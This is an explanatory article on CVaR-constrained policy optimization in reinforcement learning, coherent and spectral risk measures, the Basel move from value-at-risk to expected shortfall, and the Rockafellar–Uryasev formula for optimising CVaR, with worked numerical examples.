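# CVaR-Constrained Policy Optimization and Coherent Risk Measures as Constraints

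## Limiting the average, the quantile and the tail of a cost

CVaR-constrained policy optimization is a family of methods for training an agent to maximize its average reward while keeping the mean cost of its worst outcomes under a fixed limit. Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) is the average of a random cost over a chosen share of its worst cases, such as the worst 5%. The measure comes from finance and is one of the coherent risk measures, a class defined by four axioms. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error, adopted it because the usual safety requirement limits only the average cost.

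### The constrained decision problem

At each time step t the agent observes a state sₜ, such as the position and speed of a robot, and chooses an action aₜ. The environment then returns a reward and moves to a new state, often with some randomness. The agent's policy π(a | s; θ) gives the probability of choosing action a in state s, where θ denotes the adjustable parameters, usually the weights of a neural network. One complete run is called a trajectory, or episode, and R is the sum of its rewards.

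A second signal, the cost, measures safety separately from the reward. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) gives the example of a controller that must keep a process below a maximum temperature. A step that ends above the maximum incurs a high cost, and any other step incurs little or none. Because the cost is separate, the designer need not decide in advance how much output to give up to avoid one overheated step. The cumulative cost Z is the sum of the costs in an episode, sometimes with later steps discounted. Z varies between episodes under the same policy because the environment, and often the policy itself, is random.

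The standard formulation, the constrained Markov decision process, limits the expected value of Z:

maximise E[R] over θ, subject to E[Z] ≤ ℓ

Here ℓ is the cost limit, and "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. The guarantee is statistical, so the controller may overheat the process on any given run, provided that the average cost over many runs is below ℓ.

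A policy can meet a limit on its mean cost and still far exceed that limit in some episodes. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) gives the example of a policy that incurs no cost in 90 episodes out of 100 and a cost of 100 in the other ten. Its mean cost is 10, well below a limit of 25, yet one episode in ten incurs four times the limit. Tetteh and Fleming also tested five standard algorithms, with the same limit, on navigation tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, a public set of simulated safety problems. Across the nine pairings of algorithm and task, the worst tenth of episodes averaged between 4.4 and 18.2 times the limit. In eight of the nine, the mean over all episodes exceeded the limit too. The exception was CPO (constrained policy optimization) on the PointGoal1 task, which had a mean cost of 19 and a very low reward, but averaged a cost of 139 over its worst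 tenth of episodes.

### Value-at-risk and conditional value-at-risk

Two other summaries of Z attend to its bad outcomes. Let ε be the share of worst outcomes of interest, say 0.05. The value-at-risk, VaR, is the smallest cost level that Z exceeds with probability at most ε:

VaR_ε(Z) = min { z : P(Z > z) ≤ ε }

The value-at-risk VaR_ε(Z) is a quantile of the cost Z. The limit VaR_ε(Z) ≤ ℓ is equivalent to P(Z > ℓ) ≤ ε, which engineers call a chance constraint.

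The conditional value-at-risk, which bank regulators call expected shortfall, is the mean of Z over its worst ε share. With q(u) for the u-quantile of Z,

CVaR_ε(Z) = (1/ε) × ∫ q(u) du, with u running from 1 − ε to 1

At ε = 1, CVaR is the ordinary mean, and as ε shrinks towards zero it approaches the largest cost that can occur. CVaR is never below VaR at the same ε, so a portfolio with low CVaR must also have low VaR, as Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999) note in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*.

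A small distribution shows how the three summaries part ways. Suppose Z is 0 with probability 0.90, 10 with probability 0.08 and 100 with probability 0.02. The mean is 0.8 + 2 = 2.8. For ε = 0.05 the VaR is 10, since Z exceeds 10 only 2% of the time but exceeds any level below 10 fully 10% of the time. The worst 5% of outcomes consist of the whole 2% at cost 100 and a further 3% taken from the outcomes at cost 10, so

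CVaR = (0.02 × 100 + 0.03 × 10) / 0.05 = 46

The calculation uses only part of the 8% block at cost 10. Many texts describe CVaR as the average of the outcomes at or beyond VaR, which is correct for a continuous distribution. Here that average would be 2.8 / 0.10 = 28, because it includes the whole block. The average of the outcomes strictly beyond VaR would be 100. *Value-at-Risk vs. Conditional Value-at-Risk in Risk Management and Optimization* (Sarykalin, Serraino and Uryasev, 2008) gives the general rule, which is a weighted average of VaR and the mean of everything above it. The weights here are 0.6 and 0.4, which again gives 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 100 = 46. Without splitting the block, the measure would jump as ε changes.

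Now let the worst outcome become ten times worse, at the same probability.

| Summary of Z (ε = 0.05) | Worst cost 100 | Worst cost 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.8 | 20.8 |
| VaR | 10 | 10 |
| CVaR | 46 | 406 |

VaR does not change, because it depends on how often Z exceeds a level, not on how far. With a limit of 25, both versions of the policy would satisfy a constraint on the mean or on VaR, but both would violate a constraint on CVaR.

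VaR does not depend on how large the extreme losses are, which is sometimes an advantage. Sarykalin, Serraino and Uryasev point out that VaR estimates are statistically more stable, and that CVaR can perform worse on new data when the tail is poorly modeled. Someone without trustworthy information about the 2% has little reason to trust the CVaR of 46.

A CVaR limit also does not cap the cost of any single episode, because it too limits an average. If Z is zero except in an accident of probability p, and p is no larger than ε, then CVaR equals E[Z]/ε. With ε = 0.05, limiting CVaR to 25 is then the same as limiting the mean to 1.25, which is twenty times stricter than limiting the mean to 25. An accident that happens once in 100 episodes may still cost up to 125 on average, and one that happens once in 10,000 may cost up to 12,500.

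### The tail as a constraint and as an objective

Putting CVaR in place of the mean gives the CVaR-constrained problem:

maximise E[R] over θ, subject to CVaR_ε(Z) ≤ ℓ

*Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria* (Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2015) poses the problem as minimising a main cost instead of maximising a reward, which changes only a sign. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues, 2025) likewise uses the expected reward and applies the tail measure only to the cost.

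Much research on CVaR in reinforcement learning optimises CVaR rather than constraining it. *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* (2026) minimises the CVaR of the agent's cumulative loss, and *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (2026) seeks policies with good returns in their own worst cases. In both, the agent is cautious about the task itself. Improving the better 95% of episodes does not improve the objective, because CVaR averages only the worst 5%.

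The constrained agent is risk-averse about cost and risk-neutral about reward. Suppose two policies have the same acceptable distribution of Z, and one earns a reward of 10 every time while the other earns 0 or 21 on the toss of a coin. The constrained agent prefers the gamble, whose mean is 10.5. An agent that maximises the mean of its worst 5% of rewards takes the sure 10, since the gamble's worst 5% are all zeros. Once CVaR falls below ℓ, the constrained agent gains nothing by lowering it further, whereas an agent with CVaR as its objective keeps lowering it however much average performance falls. Which formulation is preferable depends on whether harm and performance are separate quantities. They are separate for a robot that must deliver parcels without hitting people, but in portfolio management both are often the same money.

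### Policy gradients and the Lagrange multiplier

Training needs the direction in which a small change of θ raises E[R]. The difficulty is that θ acts through the probabilities of whole trajectories, which depend on an environment whose workings the agent does not know. The log-derivative identity gets round this. If p(τ; θ) is the probability of trajectory τ, then ∇p = p ∇log p, where ∇ denotes the gradient with respect to θ, and so the gradient of E[R] equals the expectation of R ∇log p. The probability of a trajectory is a product of three kinds of factor: the chance of the starting state, the policy's choices and the environment's transitions. Its logarithm is therefore a sum, and, as *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) sets out, the first and last kinds drop out on differentiation because they do not contain θ. What remains is

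∇E[R] = E[ R × Σₜ ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ; θ) ]

The agent can estimate the right-hand side by running its policy and averaging. This is the simplest form of the REINFORCE algorithm, which makes actions in high-reward episodes more likely.

A one-step case shows both that the formula works and why it is noisy. An agent takes action A with probability θ, for a reward of 10, and otherwise action B, for a reward of 4. The true slope of the average reward is 10 − 4 = 6. At θ = 0.5 the derivative of the log-probability is 2 for A and −2 for B, so single samples of the estimate are 20 and −8, and their mean is 6. Subtracting a constant from the reward leaves that mean unchanged. With 7 subtracted, both samples become exactly 6 and the noise vanishes. Murphy's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls such a term a baseline. In real problems the noise never cancels completely, but a baseline can still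 reduce it. The usual choice is a learned estimate of the value of the current state. Actor-critic methods also use the learned values to replace part of the sampled return, which allows an update at every step.

The same identity gives the gradient of the mean cost, with Z in place of R. A Lagrange multiplier then joins the two. It is a price λ ≥ 0 per unit of excess cost, and it turns the constrained problem into the search for a policy that maximises, and a price that minimises,

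L(θ, λ) = E[R] − λ (E[Z] − ℓ)

In practice, the algorithm alternates between improving the policy for the current multiplier λ and updating λ. For each update, it measures the average cost and adds a small step size times (average cost − ℓ) to λ, never letting λ fall below zero. λ therefore rises while the average cost is over the limit ℓ and falls while it is under. In theory, λ should change more slowly than the policy, so that the policy has time to respond to each value. If λ is too low, the policy breaks the limit, and if it is too high, the policy is overly cautious and earns little reward.

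How much a limit reduces reward varies greatly between tasks. In *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) trained policies on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks at several limits, with ten random seeds each. Under the update just described, tightening the mean-cost limit from 25 to 10 cut the return on PointGoal1 from 22.8 to 6.6 but left the return on PointCircle1 at about 42. They also tested a more elaborate rule for updating λ, which responds to the violation's current size and trend as well as its accumulated total. Neither rule was consistently better. On PointGoal1 at a limit of 10, the elaborate rule kept a return of 22.3, but only by exceeding the limit, with a mean cost of 27.5.

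This method does not respond to the tail of the cost as long as the term in the bracket is E[Z]. Two policies with equal mean cost produce the same change in λ, however different their worst episodes are. Chow and colleagues therefore replace E[Z] with CVaR_ε(Z). Its gradient is harder to estimate, because the boundary of the worst ε share of episodes moves whenever θ changes. To handle this, they rewrite CVaR as an expectation minimized over one extra variable, which they learn along with θ and λ.

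### Two opposite ways of writing the level

The subscript on CVaR can mean either the confidence level or the share of outcomes in the tail. In finance it is usually the confidence level, so the worst 5% is labelled 0.95. Rockafellar and Uryasev write β for the confidence level and give 0.90, 0.95 and 0.99 as the common values. Tetteh and Fleming use α for the tail share, so their 0.1 means the worst 10%. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) uses ε for the tail share but calls it a confidence level. Some works use both meanings. Chow and colleagues give a formula in which α is the confidence level, then describe the result as the average of the "worst-case α-fraction of losses". McCarthy and colleagues define CVaR with α as the tail share and, a few lines later, give a weighting in which α is the confidence level.

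For the three-outcome distribution above, "CVaR at 0.05" is 46 if 0.05 is the tail share. If 0.05 is the confidence level, CVaR is the average over the worst 95% of outcomes, which is 2.95, barely above the mean. When the wording is ambiguous, you can usually tell which is meant from the formula. A factor of 1/α in front of the integral or expectation means α is the tail share, and 1/(1 − α) means it is the confidence level.

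## Bank capital rules: from value-at-risk to expected shortfall

Bank regulators use CVaR, under the name expected shortfall, to decide how much capital a bank must hold against losses on its trading positions. The rule works much like the constraint CVaR_ε(Z) ≤ ℓ, where Z is the loss on the positions and ℓ depends on the bank's capital, so a bank that wants a riskier portfolio needs more capital first. Earlier versions of the rule used VaR.

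### The Basel Committee's change of measure

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision writes capital standards that its 27 member jurisdictions put into their own law. In 1996 it amended its first capital accord to cover market risk, the risk of losing money when prices move. The amendment let banks use their own models and made VaR the measure of risk, according to *In-depth introduction*, an article on expected shortfall in the trade publication Risk.net.

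Banks then lost heavily on trading positions in the financial crisis. In July 2009 the Committee substantially raised the requirements, according to the announcement of the Basel Committee's *Fundamental review of trading book capital requirements* (2012), but it kept VaR and added a version calibrated to a period of stress. The Basel Committee's consultation paper, *Fundamental review of the trading book* (2012), proposed expected shortfall as a measure that "better captures 'tail risk'". VaR ignores the size of losses beyond its threshold, which banks can easily exploit. For example, a bank that sells insurance against an event with a probability of 0.5% may add nothing to its 99% VaR, however large the payout.

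The Basel Committee finalised the standard in January 2019. The capital chapter of its *Internal models approach* requires banks to compute expected shortfall daily at the 97.5th percentile (ε = 0.025). For normally distributed losses with mean zero and standard deviation σ, 97.5% expected shortfall is 2.34σ, almost the same as the 2.33σ given by the old measure, 99% VaR. The gap is larger when extreme losses are more common. Under Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, a standard model of heavy tails, expected shortfall is 11% higher than VaR.

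Much of the standard deals with how to estimate the tail. A bank must calibrate expected shortfall to the worst 12 months for its current portfolio, in a record that goes back at least to 2007. It starts from losses over ten days and scales them up for positions that take longer to sell or hedge, with horizons of up to 120 days. A year has about 250 trading days, so a bank that simulates directly from one year's history has only about six observations in the 2.5% tail. For risk factors with too little price data to model, the Committee requires a separate stress scenario that is at least as prudent as the expected shortfall calculation. A bank that cannot offer a scenario acceptable to its supervisor must assume the maximum possible loss.

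Adoption has been slow. By the Basel Committee's count, the revised market risk standards were in force in nearly 40% of member jurisdictions at the end of September 2025, against around 80% for the revised credit risk standards. The main remaining jurisdictions were at different stages in 2026:

- In the European Union, the Commission had already postponed the rules for two years. In June 2026 it adopted an act to apply them from 1 January 2027, unless the Parliament or the Council objected. The European Commission's *Commission adopts temporary adjustments to Basel III Market Risk Rules* describes a multiplier that would offset increases in capital for three years, to protect EU banks from foreign competitors under looser rules.
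- In the United Kingdom, most of the Basel package takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the part on internal models, which contains expected shortfall, waits until 1 January 2028, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *PRA consults on adjustments to its market risk internal model approach* (2026).
- In the United States, regulators proposed in March 2026 to replace their VaR-based measure with one based on expected shortfall, as the law firm Orrick (2026) summarised.

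Even where the rules apply, a bank may avoid the calculation by using the standardised approach, in which the regulator prescribes the formulas and the bank needs no model of its own. Wood (2026) reported in *Already under FRTB, some banks hope for modelling reprieve* that BMO and UBS both chose this approach. FRTB is the industry's abbreviation for the Committee's review. Risk managers expected a further loosening of the rules to increase the use of internal models only slightly, according to Wilkes (2026) in *FRTB revamp won't restore models to past glory, risk managers say*.

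### Four axioms for a measure of risk

The theoretical case against VaR is older than the Committee's proposal. Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, set out four properties that they thought a measure of risk should have, and called any measure with all four coherent. Föllmer and Weber (2015), in *The Axiomatic Approach to Risk Measures for Capital Determination*, credit them with starting the theory on which later work builds. Artzner and colleagues wrote about the future value of a financial position. For a cost Z, where large values are bad, their axioms for a measure ρ become:

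- Monotonicity: if Z ≤ Z′ in every outcome, then ρ(Z) ≤ ρ(Z′)
- Translation invariance: ρ(Z + c) = ρ(Z) + c for every constant c
- Positive homogeneity: ρ(bZ) = b ρ(Z) for every b ≥ 0
- Subadditivity: ρ(Z + Z′) ≤ ρ(Z) + ρ(Z′)

Monotonicity means that a risk measure never rates an agent as safer for doing worse. A popular measure in robotics, the mean plus a multiple of the variance, violates it. Majumdar and Pavone (2017), in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, compare two controllers under four equally likely disturbances. The first incurs costs of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the second 2, 2, 3 and 4. The first has a lower cost under one disturbance and the same cost under the others, but its costs are more spread out. Its mean plus variance is therefore 3.75, against 3.44 for the second, so a robot that minimises this measure picks the second.

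Translation invariance means that a certain cost uses up exactly its own amount of the limit. If every route to the goal crosses a strip that costs 5, an agent with a limit of 25 has 20 left for uncertain costs. Positive homogeneity means that changing units doesn't change which policies are accepted, as long as the limit is rescaled to match. For example, a designer can measure time in the forbidden zone in seconds instead of minutes and multiply the limit by 60.

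Subadditivity lets a designer split an overall risk limit into separate limits. Suppose one limit holds the risk from collisions to 10 and another holds the risk from overheating to 15. Under a subadditive measure, the risk of the total cost is then at most 25, whether or not collisions and overheating tend to happen together. Without subadditivity, an agent can satisfy every separate limit while the risk of its total cost exceeds their sum.

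CVaR, the ordinary mean and the worst possible cost all satisfy the four axioms, so a coherent measure need not be cautious. The axioms rule out certain inconsistencies, but the designer must still decide how much weight to give the tail.

### Two hazards that value-at-risk misses

VaR satisfies the first three axioms and fails the fourth. Consider two independent hazards, A and B, each of which costs 100 with probability 0.04 and nothing otherwise. With ε = 0.05, the VaR of each is zero, because each cost exceeds zero only 4% of the time. At least one hazard occurs with probability 1 − 0.96² = 0.0784, which is more than 5%, and both occur with probability 0.0016, so the VaR of the total cost is 100.

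For CVaR, the worst 5% of outcomes for one hazard consists of the 4% that cost 100 and a further 1% that cost nothing, which gives 0.04 × 100 / 0.05 = 80. For the total, it consists of the 0.16% that cost 200 and a further 4.84% that cost 100:

CVaR = (0.0016 × 200 + 0.0484 × 100) / 0.05 = 103.2

| Measure (ε = 0.05) | A alone | B alone | Sum of the two | A and B together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VaR | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
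| CVaR | 80 | 80 | 160 | 103.2 |

An agent that checks each hazard separately with VaR finds no risk. The gap widens as hazards are added. With twenty independent hazards of this kind, each still has a VaR of zero, but at least one occurs in 56% of episodes and the VaR of their total is 200.

The Basel capital formula depends on this property. A bank computes expected shortfall once for its whole portfolio and once for each of five classes of risk, such as interest rates and equities. It adds up the five class figures and averages that sum with the whole-portfolio figure. The Committee's aim was to limit how much diversification can lower a bank's capital requirement. If A and B were two such classes and ε were 0.05, the formula would give (103.2 + 160) / 2 = 131.6, which is above the whole-portfolio figure of 103.2. With VaR, the same average would be (100 + 0) / 2 = 50, so the averaging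 would halve the requirement instead of raising it.

Daníelsson and co-authors found in 2005 that VaR is subadditive in most practical cases. For assets whose returns have heavy, but not extremely heavy, tails, violations disappear far enough out in the tail. Even the example of the two hazards violates subadditivity only for ε between 0.04 and 0.0784. At ε = 0.03, each hazard has a VaR of 100, and the VaR of the total is also 100, well below the limit of 200 that subadditivity sets.

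This defence is fairly good for a portfolio of ordinary shares, whose value changes a little every day. It is weaker for loans and insurance-like contracts, which usually lose nothing and occasionally lose a great deal. A learning agent's safety cost often follows the same pattern. For example, a robot that avoids people in most episodes and hits someone in a few has a cost distribution like that of hazard A. Its designer rarely knows in advance whether the chosen ε lies in the range where VaR fails.

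### The worst case over a set of probabilities

Coherent measures have a second description, which mathematicians call the dual representation. For a finite number of outcomes, a measure is coherent exactly when it has the form

ρ(Z) = max { E_Q[Z] : Q in 𝒬 }

where 𝒬 is a closed, convex set of probability distributions over the outcomes. To compute the risk, one takes every distribution in the set, works out the mean cost under each, and keeps the largest. Artzner and colleagues described this as the universality of scenario-based methods. Choosing a coherent measure thus amounts to choosing how wrong the original probabilities P might be.

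For CVaR, the set 𝒬 contains every distribution that gives no outcome more than 1/ε times its original probability:

Q(ω) ≤ P(ω) / ε for every outcome ω

With ε = 0.05, an imaginary adversary may make any outcome up to 20 times as likely, provided the probabilities still add up to 1. In the earlier example (costs of 0, 10 and 100, with probabilities 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02), the adversary raises the probability of the cost of 100 from 0.02 to the maximum of 0.4 and puts the remaining 0.6 on the cost of 10, leaving none on the cost of 0. The mean cost becomes 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 10 = 46, which is the CVaR.

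The dual form also explains why CVaR is subadditive. Against hazard A alone, the adversary raises the probability of A from 0.04 to 0.8, for a mean of 80, and it can do the same against B alone. When both hazards count towards one total, it must choose a single distribution for the pair. It can raise the probability that both occur only from 0.0016 to 0.032, so it cannot make A and B each 80% likely. The highest mean total it can reach is 103.2, with each hazard 51.6% likely, compared with 160 when it chooses a distribution for each hazard separately. In general, choosing one distribution for the total never gives a higher mean than choosing separately for each hazard and adding the results.

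A CVaR limit therefore also protects against some error in the model, including some changes in an agent's environment. But each Q in 𝒬 only rescales the probabilities under P, so an accident with probability zero under P also has probability zero under every Q and does not affect CVaR at any ε.

### Spectral measures and their building block

CVaR gives equal weight to everything in the worst ε share and none to the rest. Acerbi, in *Spectral Measures of Risk* (2002), allowed the weight to vary. With q(u) again the u-quantile, a spectral measure is

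ρ(Z) = ∫ φ(u) q(u) du, with u running from 0 to 1

The weighting function φ must be non-negative, never decrease as u rises, and integrate to 1. The second condition means a worse outcome never gets less weight than a better one. For the mean, φ = 1 throughout. For CVaR, φ = 0 up to u = 1 − ε and φ = 1/ε beyond it. VaR breaks the second condition because it puts all its weight on one quantile and none on the worse outcomes above it.

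Any weighting function that meets the conditions is a stack of CVaR steps of different widths. Every spectral measure is therefore a weighted average of CVaRs:

ρ(Z) = ∫ CVaR_ε(Z) ν(dε)

where ν assigns weights that sum to 1 to the possible values of ε. The simplest mixture puts half the weight on ε = 1, which is the mean, and half on ε = 0.05. For the three-outcome cost this gives (2.8 + 46) / 2 = 24.4. The corresponding φ is 0.5 for the better 95% of outcomes and 10.5 for the worst 5%. A policy with this cost would just pass a limit of 25 on the mixture, although it fails the same limit on CVaR by a wide margin. In exchange, the mixture responds to costs in ordinary episodes, which CVaR at 0.05 ignores.

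### The dispute over positive homogeneity

Under positive homogeneity, a position ten times as large is exactly ten times as risky. Critics in finance replied that it may be more than ten times as risky, because a bank can sell a small holding at the market price, but selling a very large one in a hurry drives the price down.

This objection led several mathematicians, among them Föllmer and Schied in 2002, to study convex risk measures. They kept monotonicity and translation invariance and replaced the other two axioms with one weaker condition:

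ρ(tZ + (1 − t)Z′) ≤ t ρ(Z) + (1 − t) ρ(Z′) for t between 0 and 1

Under a convex risk measure, the risk of a mix of two positions is still at most the weighted average of their risks, but scaling up a position may increase its risk more than proportionally. In the dual form, a convex measure subtracts a penalty that depends on Q from E_Q[Z], so the adversary may choose less plausible distributions but incurs a larger penalty for them. A coherent measure is the special case in which the penalty for each Q is either zero or infinite.

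The entropic risk measure, which control engineers have long used, is convex but not coherent:

ρ(Z) = (1/β) log E[exp(βZ)]

With β = 0.01, a loss of 100 with probability 0.04 has an entropic risk of 6.6. If the loss is 1,000 instead, the entropic risk is 678, about a hundred times as much. CVaR at 0.05 rises only tenfold, from 80 to 800.

A designer who thinks that injuring ten people is more than ten times as bad as injuring one can often keep a homogeneous risk measure and make an agent's safety cost more than ten times as high for the larger accident. The risk measure then only has to account for uncertainty. A bank has less freedom to adjust its costs this way, because they are sums of money.

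### Backtesting and elicitability

A supervisor must also be able to check a bank's forecasts against its later losses, and VaR has an advantage over expected shortfall for this purpose. The backtesting chapter of the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach* still uses it. Each day the bank compares its loss with the model's one-day 99% VaR and counts an exception if the loss was larger. A correct model should produce about 2.5 exceptions in 250 trading days. The capital multiplier stays at 1.5 for up to four exceptions, rises in steps from 1.70 to 1.92 for five to nine, and reaches 2.0 for ten or more, at which point the bank may also lose permission to use the model. Individual trading desks also face a test at 97.5%, and a desk with more than 30 exceptions in a year must use the standardised approach.

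The backtest counts a loss just above VaR and a loss fifty times as large as one exception each. It can therefore show that the VaR estimate is wrong, but it can barely detect errors in the estimated average loss beyond VaR, on which the capital requirement depends.

Paul Embrechts, a mathematician at ETH Zürich, argued that the Committee should stay with VaR because nobody could properly backtest expected shortfall, as Risk.net reported in *Mooted VAR substitute cannot be back-tested, says top quant*. The technical issue behind such objections is elicitability. Suppose a forecaster states a number x, the outcome is z, and the forecaster receives a penalty S(x, z). A statistic is elicitable if some penalty function makes its true value the forecast with the lowest expected penalty. Squared error does this for the mean. Absolute error does it for a quantile, and hence for VaR, if forecasts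 that are too high and too low are weighted differently. Gneiting proved in 2011 that no penalty function does it for expected shortfall alone.

An example shows why. At ε = 0.05, the three-outcome cost has a CVaR of 46, and so does a cost that is always 46. Suppose some penalty function made 46 the best forecast for both. If a fair coin decides which cost applies, the expected penalty for any forecast is the average of its expected penalties under the two costs, so 46 would still be the best forecast. But the worst 5% of outcomes now consists of 1% at a cost of 100 and 4% at a cost of 46, which gives a CVaR of 56.8. Therefore, no penalty function can make the CVaR the best forecast for all three costs.

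Fissler and Ziegel proved in 2016 that VaR and expected shortfall are nevertheless elicitable as a pair, so a suitable penalty can be used to judge a forecaster who states both. The coin-toss example does not contradict this, because the two original costs have different VaRs, 10 and 46, so no single pair of numbers is right for both.

Elicitability matters most for ranking competing forecasts. Testing whether a single model is acceptable does not require it, and Acerbi and Székely proposed such tests for expected shortfall in 2014. Embrechts's objection was therefore too strong if it meant that backtesting is impossible, though any such test still relies on only a few tail days a year. Similarly, a developer with two learned estimates of an agent's CVaR cannot rank them on fresh episodes using a penalty on CVaR alone, but can do so if each estimate comes with a VaR.

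### The case for risk axioms in robotics

Majumdar and Pavone argue that robots need such axioms as much as banks do. Most robot planners at the time used either the expected cost or the worst case. They write that a passenger would not be reassured by a self-driving car that avoids crashing on average, and that a car that had to rule out every crash would never drive. The useful risk measures lie between these extremes, but roboticists had paid little attention to which of them are reasonable.

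They give the axioms a concrete meaning by imagining a Robot Certification Agency that requires a deposit before a robot may operate. The deposit ρ(Z) must satisfy the agency that the owner can pay for repairs, crashes and other costs, all measured in money. Each axiom is then a condition on the deposit. For example, subadditivity means that the deposit for two robots operating together should be no larger than the sum of their separate deposits, since one robot may make up for the other's failure.

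They add two axioms to the original four. Comonotone additivity requires that when two costs always rise and fall together, the risk of their sum equals the sum of their risks, because diversification then brings no benefit. Law invariance requires two costs with the same distribution to have the same risk. The measures that satisfy all six axioms are the weighted averages of CVaRs, which are Acerbi's spectral measures with the worst case included as a limit.

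Majumdar and Pavone's example against VaR shows that VaR ignores the size of extreme costs, a separate fault from its lack of subadditivity. At ε = 0.3, a robot that minimises VaR accepts a one-in-five chance of a cost of ten billion to lower its VaR from 2 to 1.99. Chance constraints share this fault. Majumdar and Pavone accept them for yes-or-no events such as hitting an obstacle, but not where accidents differ in severity.

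The Basel Committee's change of measure has been cited as evidence of the axioms' influence. In its 2012 summary, the Committee gave tail risk as the reason for the switch and did not mention coherence, so the switch supports attention to the tail more clearly than it supports the axioms. The assumption that costs are money also fits some robots better than others. Many safety benchmarks count one point for each step in a forbidden area, and no deposit of money corresponds to a point. For these benchmarks, the argument about dividing a safety budget is probably the better reason to want subadditivity, because it does not depend on money.

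Majumdar and Pavone themselves doubt that subadditivity and comonotone additivity belong in every application. Their example is a humanoid robot whose cost has one term for leaning away from the vertical and another for looking away from a target. The robot cannot perform the two tasks separately, so it is unclear what the sum of their separate risks would represent. They suggest that designers of such low-level controllers might drop or replace the two axioms, but keep the full set for high-level decisions in which a robot can spread its risks.

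## A portfolio problem: the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula

A portfolio's CVaR is the mean of the worst ε fraction of its losses, and which losses those are depends on the holdings. If an investor moves money from stocks into bonds, the loss changes in every scenario, and so does the VaR, the threshold above which the averaging starts. A direct method for limiting CVaR would therefore have to find the VaR of each candidate portfolio first, and VaR is hard to work with because it can have many local minima as a function of the holdings.

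Rockafellar and Uryasev found a way to compute CVaR without knowing the VaR in advance. Their formula, which the *Journal of Risk* published in 2000, is

CVaR_ε(Z) = min over ν of F(ν), where F(ν) = ν + E[(Z − ν)⁺] / ε

Here ν is a trial threshold, which can be any number, and (Z − ν)⁺ is the amount by which the cost Z exceeds ν, or zero if Z is below ν.

### Why the minimum equals CVaR

Raising ν by a small amount raises the first term of F by the same amount. It also reduces the excess in every outcome that costs more than ν, which lowers the second term. The slope of F is therefore

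F′(ν) = 1 − P(Z > ν) / ε

The slope of F is negative while more than an ε share of outcomes lies above ν, and positive once less than an ε share does. For a continuous distribution, it is zero where P(Z > ν) = ε, which makes ν the VaR. There, the average excess E[(Z − ν)⁺] equals ε × (E[Z | Z > ν] − ν). Substituting this into F cancels ε and ν and leaves E[Z | Z > ν], the mean of the worst ε share of outcomes. Stanford University's lecture slides *Chance constrained optimization* give the same derivation.

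The formula also works for the three-outcome cost used earlier (0, 10 and 100, with probabilities 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02), whose CVaR at ε = 0.05 is 46:

| Trial threshold ν | Average excess E[(Z − ν)⁺] | F(ν) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.8 | 56 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 46 |
| 15 | 1.7 | 49 |
| 100 | 0 | 100 |

The slope of F is 1 − 0.10/0.05 = −1 for ν between 0 and 10, and 1 − 0.02/0.05 = 0.6 for ν between 10 and 100. F is therefore lowest at ν = 10, which is the VaR.

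### From the formula to a constraint

Since F(ν) is never below CVaR, any ν with F(ν) ≤ ℓ proves that the portfolio meets the limit. With ℓ = 50, the threshold ν = 15 satisfies this condition, even though the VaR is 10. The threshold ν = 0 gives F(0) = 56, which doesn't show whether the portfolio meets the limit. A badly chosen ν can therefore make an acceptable portfolio look unacceptable, but it can't make an unacceptable portfolio look acceptable, provided that the expectation is exact.

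An optimiser can therefore treat ν as one more variable and search for it together with the portfolio x:

maximise expected return over x and ν, subject to ν + E[(Z(x) − ν)⁺] / ε ≤ ℓ

Rockafellar and Uryasev proved in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* (2002) that this problem has the same best portfolios as the original one. Their result also allows several CVaR limits at once, such as one on the worst 10% of losses and another on the worst 1%, each with its own ν. If a limit is not binding, the optimiser may return a ν far from the VaR, because any ν that certifies the constraint is sufficient.

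For a fixed ν, the constraint becomes E[(Z − ν)⁺] ≤ ε(ℓ − ν), which is an ordinary limit on an average. In the example with ν = 10, the average excess is 1.8, which is within the limit of 0.05 × 40 = 2.

### Convexity

A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. Minimising a convex function over a convex set is comparatively easy, because any local minimum is also the global minimum.

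The loss on a portfolio is linear, and hence convex, in the amounts held, x. The excess of the loss over ν is therefore jointly convex in x and ν, and so is its average over scenarios. Minimising a jointly convex function over one variable leaves a convex function of the other, so CVaR is convex in the decision whenever the cost in each scenario is.

VaR lacks this property. Suppose an investor divides a sum between two loans that behave like the independent hazards A and B of the previous section. Each loan would lose 100 with probability 0.04 if it held all the money. With ε = 0.05, the VaR is zero when all the money is in one loan and rises to 50 at an even split. A search for the lowest VaR that starts with 40% in A ends with nothing in A, and one that starts with 60% ends with everything in A. The CVaR is 80 when all the money is in one loan and falls steadily to 51.6 at the even split,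 so a search for the lowest CVaR reaches the even split from any starting point.

Rockafellar and Uryasev explain the difference through their formula, in which CVaR is the minimum value of F and VaR is the point where F reaches that minimum. A small change in the portfolio can move this point a long way while hardly changing the minimum value. VaR can still be optimised, and Sarykalin and colleagues reported in 2008 that their software could handle such problems with thousands of variables and hundreds of thousands of scenarios.

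### A linear program for sampled scenarios

In practice the investor replaces the expectation with an average over N sampled or historical scenarios. Let Z_k(x) be the loss of portfolio x in scenario k. One extra variable u_k per scenario stands for the excess over ν, and the constraint CVaR ≤ ℓ becomes

ν + (u₁ + … + u_N) / (εN) ≤ ℓ

u_k ≥ Z_k(x) − ν and u_k ≥ 0 for every k

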